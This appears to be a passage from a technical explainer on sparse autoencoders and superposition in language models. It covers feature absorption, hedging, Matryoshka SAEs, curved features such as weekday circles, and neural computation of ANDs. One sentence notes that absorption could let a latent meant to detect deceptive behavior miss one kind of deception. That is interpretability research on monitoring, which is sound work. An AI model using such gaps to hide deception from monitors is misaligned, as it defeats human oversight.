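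In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for variants of the word "short" activated instead. Its decoder direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the probe, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Removing this latent strongly affected the model's answer, but the effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

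The incentive is the same as for the red square. "Short" always starts with S, so its activation vector contains both features. Two separate latents have a total activation of 2, while a single latent in the combined direction has an activation of 1.41. But absorption requires no extra latents, because the SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and one for "short" either way. The SAE adds some of the "starts with S" direction to the second latent's decoder direction and adjusts the first latent's encoder weights so that it stays off for "short". Chanin and colleagues proved that, for two perpendicular features of equal strength, any increase in absorption lowers the L1 penalty while keeping the reconstruction perfect.

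They confirmed this with an SAE that had four latents for four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the first latent switched off whenever the second feature was active. When the second feature occurred alone 5 percent of the time, without the first, absorption was partial. The first latent stayed on when both features were active, but its value fell from 1 to 0.67.

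For real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as the number of words with absorption divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. They count a word only if none of the main latents for its letter activate and one other latent has a much larger effect on the answer than the rest, so the rate is probably an underestimate. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active latents per token.

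Absorption is a problem for monitoring because a latent for deceptive behavior could look accurate in every example someone inspects and still fail to activate on one kind of deception.

### Hedging

SAEs that are too small have a different problem. When an SAE has a latent for one feature but none for a second, correlated feature, the latent includes part of the second feature's direction (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*).

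Suppose an SAE with one latent has to represent two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first feature is active on a quarter of the inputs, and the second is active on a fifth of those inputs and no others. If the latent follows the first feature exactly, the reconstruction misses the second feature on 5 percent of the inputs, and the average squared error is 0.05. Without biases, the best direction is about (0.97, 0.23), with an error of 0.038. This direction makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the first feature is alone and much better when both are active. The SAE that the researchers trained in this setting learned a similar mixture, with a latent about a quarter as similar to the second feature as to the first.

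A stronger L1 penalty does not prevent this mixture, because including the second feature never makes the latent active on additional inputs. A stronger penalty did prevent hedging in a case where the second feature sometimes occurred alone and the correlation was weak. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty had no effect.

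To look for hedging in a real SAE, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents for Gemma-2-2B and continued training. The new latent learned to detect CSS files, the style sheets that web pages link to. Several of the old latents lost some of the new latent's direction, which should not have happened if they had contained none of this feature. The one that lost the most tracked "rel", the HTML attribute often used to link style sheets.

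They also developed a general measure, the hedging degree. To compute it, they add 64 latents to an SAE, continue training, and compare the result with the same SAE trained for equally long without them. The hedging degree is how far the old decoder directions move on average within the space spanned by the new ones, minus how far they move within the space spanned by 64 random directions. It was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than in larger ones, but remained above zero even in the largest SAE, which had 65,536.

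| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Several narrow latents replace a general one | A general latent is silent when a more specific one is active | A latent includes part of another feature's direction |
| Main cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for sparsity when one feature implies another | Reconstruction loss when latents are too few and features are correlated |
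| Reported effect of a larger dictionary | More splitting | More absorption | Less hedging |

Changing the number of latents can therefore reduce one problem while making another worse.

### An SAE trained on latents

If large SAEs learn combinations, it should be possible to take their latents apart. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used an average of four to rebuild each direction. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

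Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini correctly picked the original latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The second SAE's directions resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents trained directly on the network's activations. This supports the prediction that larger SAEs combine the latents of smaller ones.

This result doesn't prove that the network itself has no separate feature for Einstein. The second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of the Einstein direction could be specific to him. The word experiments of Prieto and colleagues also showed that related features can have similar directions in the network itself. An "Einstein" feature might therefore overlap with a "scientist" feature without being a combination that the SAE created.

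### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to keep general latents intact as the dictionary grows. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one list of latents but require the beginning of the list to work on its own. With nested dictionaries of 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, for example, the reconstruction loss is

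|h − ĥ₁₂₈|² + |h − ĥ₅₁₂|² + |h − ĥ₂₀₄₈|²

where ĥ₁₂₈ is the reconstruction from the first 128 latents alone, and so on.

One of their examples comes from a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent. In a Matryoshka SAE, a "Lily" latent late in the list could not contribute to the smaller reconstructions, so those reconstructions would get worse if the general latent did not activate on "Lily".

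On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than ordinary SAEs and were better at detecting and removing concepts. These results often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs got worse. But Matryoshka SAEs have a slightly higher reconstruction error and take somewhat longer to train.

Matryoshka SAEs also have more hedging, because the smallest nested dictionary has to reconstruct everything with few latents. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging against absorption. For a general feature and a more specific one that implies it, absorption subtracts some of the specific feature from the general latent's encoder weights, while hedging adds some. The two effects can cancel if the smaller dictionaries' reconstructions have less weight in the loss. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each nested dictionary about 0.75 times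 the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. However, no single weight can cancel the effects for every feature.

### Different seeds, different latents

SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Peng and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested (Matryoshka) training does not guarantee that the same useful latents appear in every run or at every level of sparsity.

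The disagreement has at least two possible causes. Training can get stuck in different solutions. Anders and colleagues, for example, trained five toy SAEs with the same settings and got different latents. The dictionary may also be too small. If a layer has a million features and an SAE has 16,000 latents, giving a latent to any one of many rare features would lower the loss by almost the same amount, so chance could decide which of them get one. In that case, the network could still have a definite set of features, with each SAE recovering a different sample of the rare ones. Either way, if one SAE has no latent for a feature, that is weak evidence that the network lacks the feature.

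### Adding adjectives to nouns

If latents match features and the network composes features by addition, a yellow shovel should activate the latents for a shovel and some additional ones for yellow. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (August 2026). They placed nouns in the sentence "This is a …" and added up to five compatible adjectives, such as those for color, size or condition. They did this for 200 sequences and compared which latents were active at the noun.

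Typically, 20 to 60 percent of the noun's original latents were no longer active once adjectives came before it. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. The general pattern held for models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In a control experiment on artificial activations with known features, the latents that sufficiently large SAEs used for two features together were close to the union of those for each alone, as expected.

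Absorption could explain some of the losses, since a latent for "yellow shovel" might replace the one for "shovel". But Matryoshka SAEs, which should reduce absorption, showed a similar pattern. Bolik and colleagues also applied each layer's SAE to earlier layers. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active earlier in the computation. At the noun, around 80 percent of these were close to their threshold and few were strongly negative, so most had faded rather than been actively suppressed.

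These results rule out treating the set of active latents as a stable list of an object's properties. They are weaker evidence against composition in the network, because adding an adjective changes more than the object's description. In "a yellow shovel", "shovel" doesn't directly follow "a", so a latent for nouns after an article should switch off. The network may also represent different information about the next word after "yellow shovel" than after "shovel". The experiment can't fully separate such changes in what the network represents from SAE errors.

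### The case for stable features

All these findings make latents look like products of the SAE's size, sparsity and seed. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues presented the strongest case against this view. Their theory assumes that a network has a fixed set of features, which they call atomic, and that at most K are active on any input. They proved that an SAE with too few latents for all the features should still recover the most common ones if it can use K latents per input and its loss is close to the lowest possible. Larger SAEs should keep these features and add rarer ones.

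More exactly, the theorem guarantees recovery of a feature if its frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common, where m is here the number of latents. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers only on the order of √m features, or about 360 for an SAE with 131,072 latents. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more. The theorem guarantees nothing about the remaining latents, so it is compatible with SAEs learning different rare features when trained with different seeds.

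About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents reappeared in every larger SAE, which fits this theory. Comparing the latents' activity instead of their directions gave figures of 60 percent for one embedding model and 66 percent for the other. In SAEs trained on different collections of text, between 26 and 59 percent of the directions matched, compared with at most 15 percent for PCA, so the agreement does not just reflect similar data.

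Their most surprising prediction is that splitting should reverse as the SAE gets more latents. Suppose a network has features for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every pet in the data is a dog or a cat. If the SAE has one latent for these features, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little "dog" and "cat", as in hedging. With two latents, the SAE learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so the general latent disappears. With three, it can learn each feature separately, and the general latent returns.

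Peng and colleagues found this pattern for inputs that start with the letter "a". The table shows how often the latent for "a" was active on inputs with four different beginnings:

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the medium-sized SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the "a" latent, and their directions contained part of the "a" direction. In the largest SAE, the directions for different beginnings were almost perpendicular. Across tests on word beginnings, cities and biological species, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents detected both general and specific properties best on average.

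However, the smaller SAEs also used fewer active latents per text (32) than the largest (128). When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. The main cause of splitting may therefore be too strict a limit on active latents, as the red square example also suggests. An SAE that can use as many latents as the network has active features gains nothing from merging features to stay within the limit.

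### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from asking different questions. Leask and colleagues asked how much of a larger SAE is new, while Peng and colleagues asked how much of a smaller SAE persists in a larger one. Both shares can be high because the larger SAE has so many more latents. The roughly 2,900 directions that persist from an SAE with 4,096 latents make up only about 2 percent of an SAE with 131,072, so many of the remaining latents could be combinations.

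Matching directions also can't rule out absorption. In the toy SAE of Chanin and colleagues, the general latent kept exactly the right decoder direction and only its encoder had learned the exception, so it would count as a perfect match. Comparing activity is a better test, but the correlation threshold of 0.7 that Peng and colleagues used is lenient. For a rare feature that is either on or off, a latent that misses half of its occurrences still has a correlation of about √0.5 = 0.71 with one that finds them all. The table for the letter "a" is more convincing evidence because it shows directly how many cases the latent misses.

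The two theories also make different assumptions about feature strengths. Absorption gives a perfect reconstruction if "animal" and "dog" always have the same strength. If "dog" has the value 2 while "animal" has the value 1, a latent that adds equal amounts of both adds too much "animal". The general latent would need the value −1 to correct this, but latents can't be negative, so full absorption causes an error. Peng and colleagues allow the specific feature to be stronger, which is partly why their theory predicts that general latents return. Chanin and colleagues still found partial absorption when they varied the strength of the general feature slightly. Nobody knows which assumption fits language models better.

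Researchers still disagree about whether absorption persists as SAEs grow. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption with about 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and concluded that changing the size or sparsity would not solve the problem. Peng and colleagues expect absorption to disappear in SAEs with enough latents and enough of them active. But their evidence comes from embeddings of whole texts, while the evidence for absorption comes from the residual stream at individual tokens. A direct test would repeat the first-letter task on the residual stream with SAEs of up to at least 131,072 latents and with many latents active. If Peng and colleagues are right, the latent for "starts with S" should eventually become active on "short" again.

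## Features that are not single directions

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has one fixed direction and one value. This suits a property that can be more or less present, such as "mentions a dog", but the day of the week has seven values in a repeating order. Several language models represent the days in calendar order around a circle, rather than as seven unrelated features.

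### When a feature needs several dimensions

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) allows a feature's value to be a short list of numbers. In the formula for the activation vector, a two-dimensional feature then contributes fᵢ₁·wᵢ₁ + fᵢ₂·wᵢ₂ instead of fᵢ·wᵢ. The contributions of different features are still added together, so composition as addition can remain true.

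Any two ordinary features could be combined into one two-dimensional feature in this way. Engels and colleagues therefore call a multidimensional feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into either of the following:

- **Independent parts.** The latitude and longitude of a place, for example, might be two separate features.
- **Parts that never occur together.** If each breed of dog has its own direction and only one breed is active at a time, the breeds are separate features.

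A circle cannot be split in either way. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has horizontal coordinate 1, its vertical coordinate must be 0, so the coordinates are not independent. Rotating the circle does not change this. The other split would require a sizable share of the points to lie on one straight line, but a line meets a circle in at most two points. Real data rarely fit such exact conditions, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a set of activation vectors comes to each kind of split.

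### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for such features. A sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from using the same few latents for every day of the week, so it should learn many latents that point to different parts of the circle. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and looked for shapes in the results.

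In GPT-2 Small, Engels et al. found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. All three were in the top 30 when they ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by their two measures. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. They found few other multidimensional features they could interpret, and could not tell whether few exist or their method had missed them.

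A circle would be convenient for calendar arithmetic. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and the days are 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart. "Two days after" is then a rotation by 102.9 degrees, which moves the point (x, y) to

(−0.22x − 0.97y, 0.97x − 0.22y)

Monday moves to (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday. Saturday, at (−0.22, −0.97), moves to (1, 0), which is Monday. The end of the week needs no special treatment. If the network instead numbered the days from 1 to 7, adding 2 to Saturday would give 8, and the network would have to subtract 7 to get Monday.

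Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B was right on 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems. Llama 3 8B was right on 29 and 143, respectively. GPT-2 failed at both tasks despite having the circles. In the two larger models, they moved the point at the word "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane they had found with the SAE worked nearly as well as one fitted to the prompts.

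These experiments are good evidence that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they rotate it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they took the part of the activation vector that holds the result of "6+8=" and copied it into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". Copying from the August question into an addition problem usually produced 14, or sometimes 114. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

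The addition itself involves circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 7 or 12. On a circle with period 10, 4 and 14 have the same position, so the angle gives the last digit. Llama therefore does use multidimensional features for this task, but not in the way the circle of months suggests.

### Seven points or a continuous ring

If the weekday circle is continuous, a point between Monday and Tuesday should represent a time such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did.

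Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times moved a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as unrelated words such as "very rainy" did, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving "Wednesday" halfway to a neighboring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large change along a direction outside the circle's plane shifted it by one to two hours.

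When a prompt left it unclear which of two days was meant, the representation moved toward the center of the circle rather than to a point on the circle between those days. In excerpts from web pages, the representations of the days formed seven separate clusters after the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

The weekday feature therefore looks more like seven points on a circle than a continuous ring. This makes it less clearly irreducible, since a straight line through two of the points contains two sevenths of the data. The order of the points still needs an explanation, which may be the correlations between words in the training text. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays have only seven values, so continuous properties such as color may behave differently.

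### How an SAE covers a curve

An SAE latent contributes a single direction, so an SAE needs several latents to represent a circle. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, four latents pointing right, up, left and down are enough. But additional latents still lower the L1 penalty, because a point close to one latent's direction needs little from any other. If the two nearest latents rebuild each point exactly, the average total activation is as follows:

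| Latents | Average total activation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

With more than four latents, a one-step encoder can only approximate this solution. Still, in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed the same trend in trained SAEs. The loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents, each active on only part of it. Counting each latent as a feature would therefore overstate the number of features, because the circle is a single feature.

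The latents that cover a curve are also unavailable for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents. The most common feature was a curve whose loss kept falling slowly as it received more latents, and all the other features were single directions. The SAE found only 3 million features because almost all its latents went to the curve.

Whether this happens in real SAEs depends on the shape of the features. When the points' distance from the center varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling early, probably because a ReLU latent needs a negative bias to be active only on a short arc, and with a fixed bias the arc's length changes with the distance. This case may be more realistic because real features often vary in strength, but Michaud and colleagues left the question open.

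### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies a curved representation in a commercial model. To predict where each line ends in text with a fixed line width, a model must track the number of characters since the last line break and compare it with the width.

The researchers used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that covers several layers. Ten of its latents tracked the character count. One was active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges widened at higher counts. The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance. The ten latents, with two or three active at a time, approximated the whole curve.

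When character counts are represented along a curve, their vectors can all have similar lengths and still be distinguishable. With evenly spaced values along a single direction, the vector for 150 characters would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for one. Transformers also rescale their activation vectors before using them, so 149 and 150 would be almost impossible to tell apart. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but this does not establish that the count is represented along a single direction.

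The curve also makes it easier to detect the end of a line. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the character count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The dot product of the two is then largest shortly before the line is full. If the count and the width were single numbers, their dot product would be ordinary multiplication, which does not peak where they match. At least one language model therefore uses rotation, although Llama-3.1-8B does not seem to use it for calendar arithmetic.

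Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the curve. When they replaced the part of the activation vector in these six dimensions with the average for another count, the model's prediction of a line break changed. Dictionaries of different sizes covered the curve with latents that had very similar ranges, although some latents split according to line width. So in this case at least, larger dictionaries did not keep adding latents along the curve. The researchers consider the latents and the curve equally valid descriptions, but the latents break a simple process into many pieces, an added difficulty they call a complexity tax.

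### Searching for curves among the latents

Gurnee and colleagues could plot the curve because they knew it represented a character count. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for curves and surfaces without knowing in advance what they represented. They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Ideally, an SAE would represent every point on a curve with the same small group of latents, one for each dimension the curve needs, but these SAEs spread each curve over a larger and partly redundant group. On the curve for calendar years, for instance, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

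Grouping latents by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss such groups, because latents for distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues used only when each latent is active. They fitted a statistical model, known in physics as the Ising model, that assigns a number to every pair of latents. The number is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for how often each latent is active and for the influence of all the others. The number should be positive for latents that jointly span a curve and negative for latents that cover separate stretches of it, so a large number of either sign suggests that two latents belong together.

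The method found groups for temperature, color and political bias, which the researchers already knew about. It also found one they had not looked for, which represents the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because latents with several roles blur the results. They also suggest that curves help explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents, since there are many equally good ways to divide up a curve.

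### Codes that use magnitude

Circles and curves still fit the idea that features occupy their own dimensions. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a code that doesn't fit this idea, found in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. These networks read one token at a time and keep a single running vector.

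The smallest networks stored a token along the same direction at every position and used its magnitude to mark the position. For example, let token a have the direction (1, 0) and token b the direction (0, 1), and let the three positions have the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence a, b, a becomes

1·(1, 0) + 0.1·(0, 1) + 0.01·(1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The network outputs the token with the largest value, which is a, and subtracts its contribution. This leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the network outputs b next, and then a again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network peels off one layer at a time. No direction stands for "a in third position". The dot product of the original vector with (1, 0) is 1.01, which adds together the contributions from the first and third positions.

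One test of this explanation was to edit a single token in the stored vector and check whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. In networks with 64 dimensions, edits based on a separate subspace for each position almost always failed, while edits based on magnitude worked 87 percent of the time. In networks with 1,024 dimensions, the edits based on separate subspaces always worked.

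The experiment disproves the claim that neural networks represent everything as directions, but it is weak evidence about language models. Only the smallest networks depended on the onion code, which suits only information that the network reads back in a fixed order. A transformer has less need for it, because it keeps a separate vector for each token. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, though they argue that large language models may need similar codes because they have so many features relative to the size of their residual stream. Hewitt's direction with four effects at four strengths is a possible parallel in a language model, but he constructed it himself.

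### Which version of the hypothesis SAEs need

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis:

- **Weak:** some or many of the features that a network uses are directions.
- **Strong:** all of them are, or the vast majority.

Smith considered the weak version well supported but the strong version speculative, because finding many linear features does not rule out other kinds. Circular features contradict the strong version if it requires every feature to be a single direction, but not if it allows features with several dimensions. Onion representations contradict the strong version under either reading, though so far they have been found only in small recurrent networks.

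SAEs probably need only the weak version, together with superposition. If many features are directions, an SAE can find useful latents for them even if it breaks up a circle or misses features in another format. The strong version matters for more ambitious plans, such as listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. For such a list, people would also need to be able to understand every direction in isolation. A direction that counts the steps of some internal procedure, for example, might make sense only to someone who already understood the procedure. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that the title should have called the strong hypothesis wrong. Smith also described SAEs as a tool for exploration and approximation.

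Smith also doubts that a network needs an explicit representation of everything it knows. A chess program might always move its knights correctly because many small heuristics combine to produce that behavior, without any feature for the rule. If so, a missing latent does not imply an undiscovered feature. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet knew of London boroughs for which its SAE had no latents. Those boroughs may have directions hidden in the SAE's dark matter, but this follows only if the strong version is true.

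## Computing with features in superposition

A layer that computes with features in superposition has to produce new features from values that already contain interference, whereas a layer that stores features only has to keep their values readable. Errors in the computed features also carry over to the next layer. For example, if each stored value is off by up to 0.05 and every layer triples the error, the error can reach 1.35 after three layers, which is more than the value of an active feature.

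Even when a probe can detect a feature, the next layer may not be able to compute with it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that linear probes can sometimes detect each of two features although no MLP layer can make their AND (whether both are active) detectable by a linear probe. A probe only needs active and inactive cases to fall on different sides of a threshold, and the gap between them can be tiny. Hänni and colleagues therefore require every readout to be within ε of the correct value, 0 or 1, on every allowed input.

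### Absolute values with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues looked for a small task that forces a network to compute. A network that only had to reproduce its input through a layer of ReLU neurons tended to avoid using the ReLU, for example by raising the biases until the neurons behaved linearly. The absolute value does require it, because

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

One neuron handles positive values and another handles negative ones. A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution.

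They then trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features of decreasing importance. The networks had only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values if no neuron was used for more than one feature. When the features were dense, each neuron was used for a single feature. When they were sparse enough, neurons were used for several features each, and the network represented more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its main feature, so the neuron looks interpretable if only those activations are checked.

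In one network, Elhage and colleagues traced how the sharing worked. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b/2), and the outputs for |a| and |b| read it with the weights 1/2 and 2:

| a, b | Neuron | Contribution to \|a\| | Contribution to \|b\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0, −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

Feature b hardly disturbs the output for a, but a alone produces a false value of 4 for b. A second neuron corrects this by firing when a is positive and lowering the output for b by, say, 5. The sum is then −1, which the output's ReLU replaces with zero. The correction causes an error if a = 1 and b = −1 occur together, because the output for b is then 2 × 2.5 − 5 = 0, but this is rare when features are sparse.

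In this experiment, each input and output has its own coordinate, and only the neurons are shared. An MLP in a transformer also has to read from and write to a residual stream where features share dimensions.

### Computing the AND of every pair

Hänni and colleagues studied a task with many more outputs. A layer receives n features, each either on or off, and has to compute the AND of every pair. A single neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so the obvious solution uses one neuron per pair. With 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

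The construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so a neuron fires when at least two of its features are active. To read the AND of "French" and "dog", we average the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

For example, suppose each neuron has a 5 percent chance of being connected to any given feature, and three features are active. The average readings are:

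| Active features | Average reading |
|---|---|
| "French", "dog" and one other | 1.05 |
| "French" and two others | 0.10 |
| Three others | 0.007 |

In the second case, a neuron in the average fires only if it is also connected to one of the two other active features, which is unlikely. With 10,000 neurons, about 25 are connected to both "French" and "dog", so averaging over them reduces some of the randomness. There are 50 times as many pairs of features as neurons in the layer.

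For a fixed number of active features k and a fixed tolerance, the number of neurons m needed to compute with n features grows only as a power of log n if each input feature has its own coordinate. If the inputs are in superposition, m grows roughly as √n. These growth rates can't be used to estimate practical network sizes. Shi and colleagues note that the first bound contains the factor log⁸n, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

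Hänni and colleagues proved that if a layer is wide enough, a suitable linear readout can recover the AND of any pair of features even if the layer's weights are random, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m. A probe for "French text that mentions a dog" might therefore succeed even if the network never uses that combination.

### Correcting errors between layers

In a deep network, the small errors in these readings would grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by following each computing layer with a correction layer. It works because the true values are only 0 or 1, so the network can round them. For example, the function

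2·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75)

turns 0.1 into 0 and 0.9 into 1. Rounding each feature separately would take two neurons per feature, more than the layer has. The construction instead rounds random combinations of features and uses the results to write a cleaner version of the same feature values.

With correction layers, a network can imitate a logical circuit that has L layers of n gates each, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. The network needs 2L layers and a width of roughly n^(2/3)·k², ignoring logarithmic factors. At a fixed k, a network of width m can therefore imitate a circuit of width around m^1.5. The method relies on features being on or off, because a feature such as the intensity of a color has no fixed set of values to round to.

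### A limit on the savings

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. They consider a network design that can compute any ordered list of N pairwise ANDs with suitable parameters. The N outputs can be ordered in N! ways, so the parameters must be able to specify at least N! different tasks. This takes at least log₂(N!) bits, or roughly N·log₂N.

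For a million ANDs, it comes to about 18 million bits, so a single square weight matrix with 8 bits per parameter would need about 1,500 neurons on each side. More generally, if the number of layers and the precision of the weights are fixed, the network needs at least on the order of √(N·log N) neurons. Equivalently, m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features, although they can store exponentially many. A similar bound holds even if the network is allowed to give wrong answers on some inputs.

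Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the limit, with on the order of √N·log N neurons. It computes the ANDs without error when at most two input features are active, and its outputs can serve as inputs to another network of the same kind.

Shi and colleagues point out that the lower bound and Hänni and colleagues' result concern different tasks, although the result seems to fall below the bound. All pairs of n features make N ≈ n²/2 outputs, so √n neurons is only about the fourth root of N. But when a network computes all pairs in a fixed order, its parameters do not have to specify which pairs to compute or in what order. The lower bound applies to a design flexible enough to handle every list of pairs, and a particular network might need fewer neurons.

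The number of neurons is a more severe limit than the width of the stored vector. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a vector of randomly placed features needs if a separate threshold unit reads each AND from it. For 100,000 features with 20 active, its approximate formulas give about 2,900 to 4,600 dimensions, depending on the threshold and how strictly errors are limited. Reading the features themselves with dot products takes about 2,700 dimensions under similar assumptions. However, reading all the ANDs takes about five billion threshold units, one for each pair of features.

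### What trained networks learn

None of these constructions shows that training finds such solutions. One simple test is whether a network can tell if a first and last name belong to the same famous person. For eight athletes, six neurons are enough if each neuron fires for the names of four athletes and each athlete activates three neurons. "Peyton Manning" then activates three neurons and counts as famous, while "Peyton Ruth" activates only two. With this method, 64 athletes would need only 12 neurons.

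Researchers trained a six-neuron network on this task and found that some neurons worked this way but others had learned a second method. The second method gives each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score, such as +2 for "Peyton" and −2 for "Manning". A correct pair sums to zero, while "Peyton Ruth" might sum to +1. Two neurons, ReLU(sum) and ReLU(−sum), can detect any mismatch among any number of people, as long as no two share a name. This method needs no superposition, but it discards the person's identity, so a network that had to recall facts about the athlete would need an additional mechanism.

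Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the AND of every pair of 100 features, usually with 1,000 neurons and three features active. Training did share neurons, but not in the way Hänni and colleagues had proposed. Instead of connecting to a few features, every neuron read all 100, with a weight of about 0.1 for some and −0.25 for the others. For any pair of features, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. The table shows their outputs with a bias of 0.05 and no other active features:

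| Weights for the pair | Neither active | Only first active | Only second active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Averaging over many neurons in each group reduces the interference from other features. Even networks with enough neurons to give every pair its own neuron tended to learn this solution, but with about ten or more active features, training began to produce cruder solutions.

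### The dispute over compressed computation

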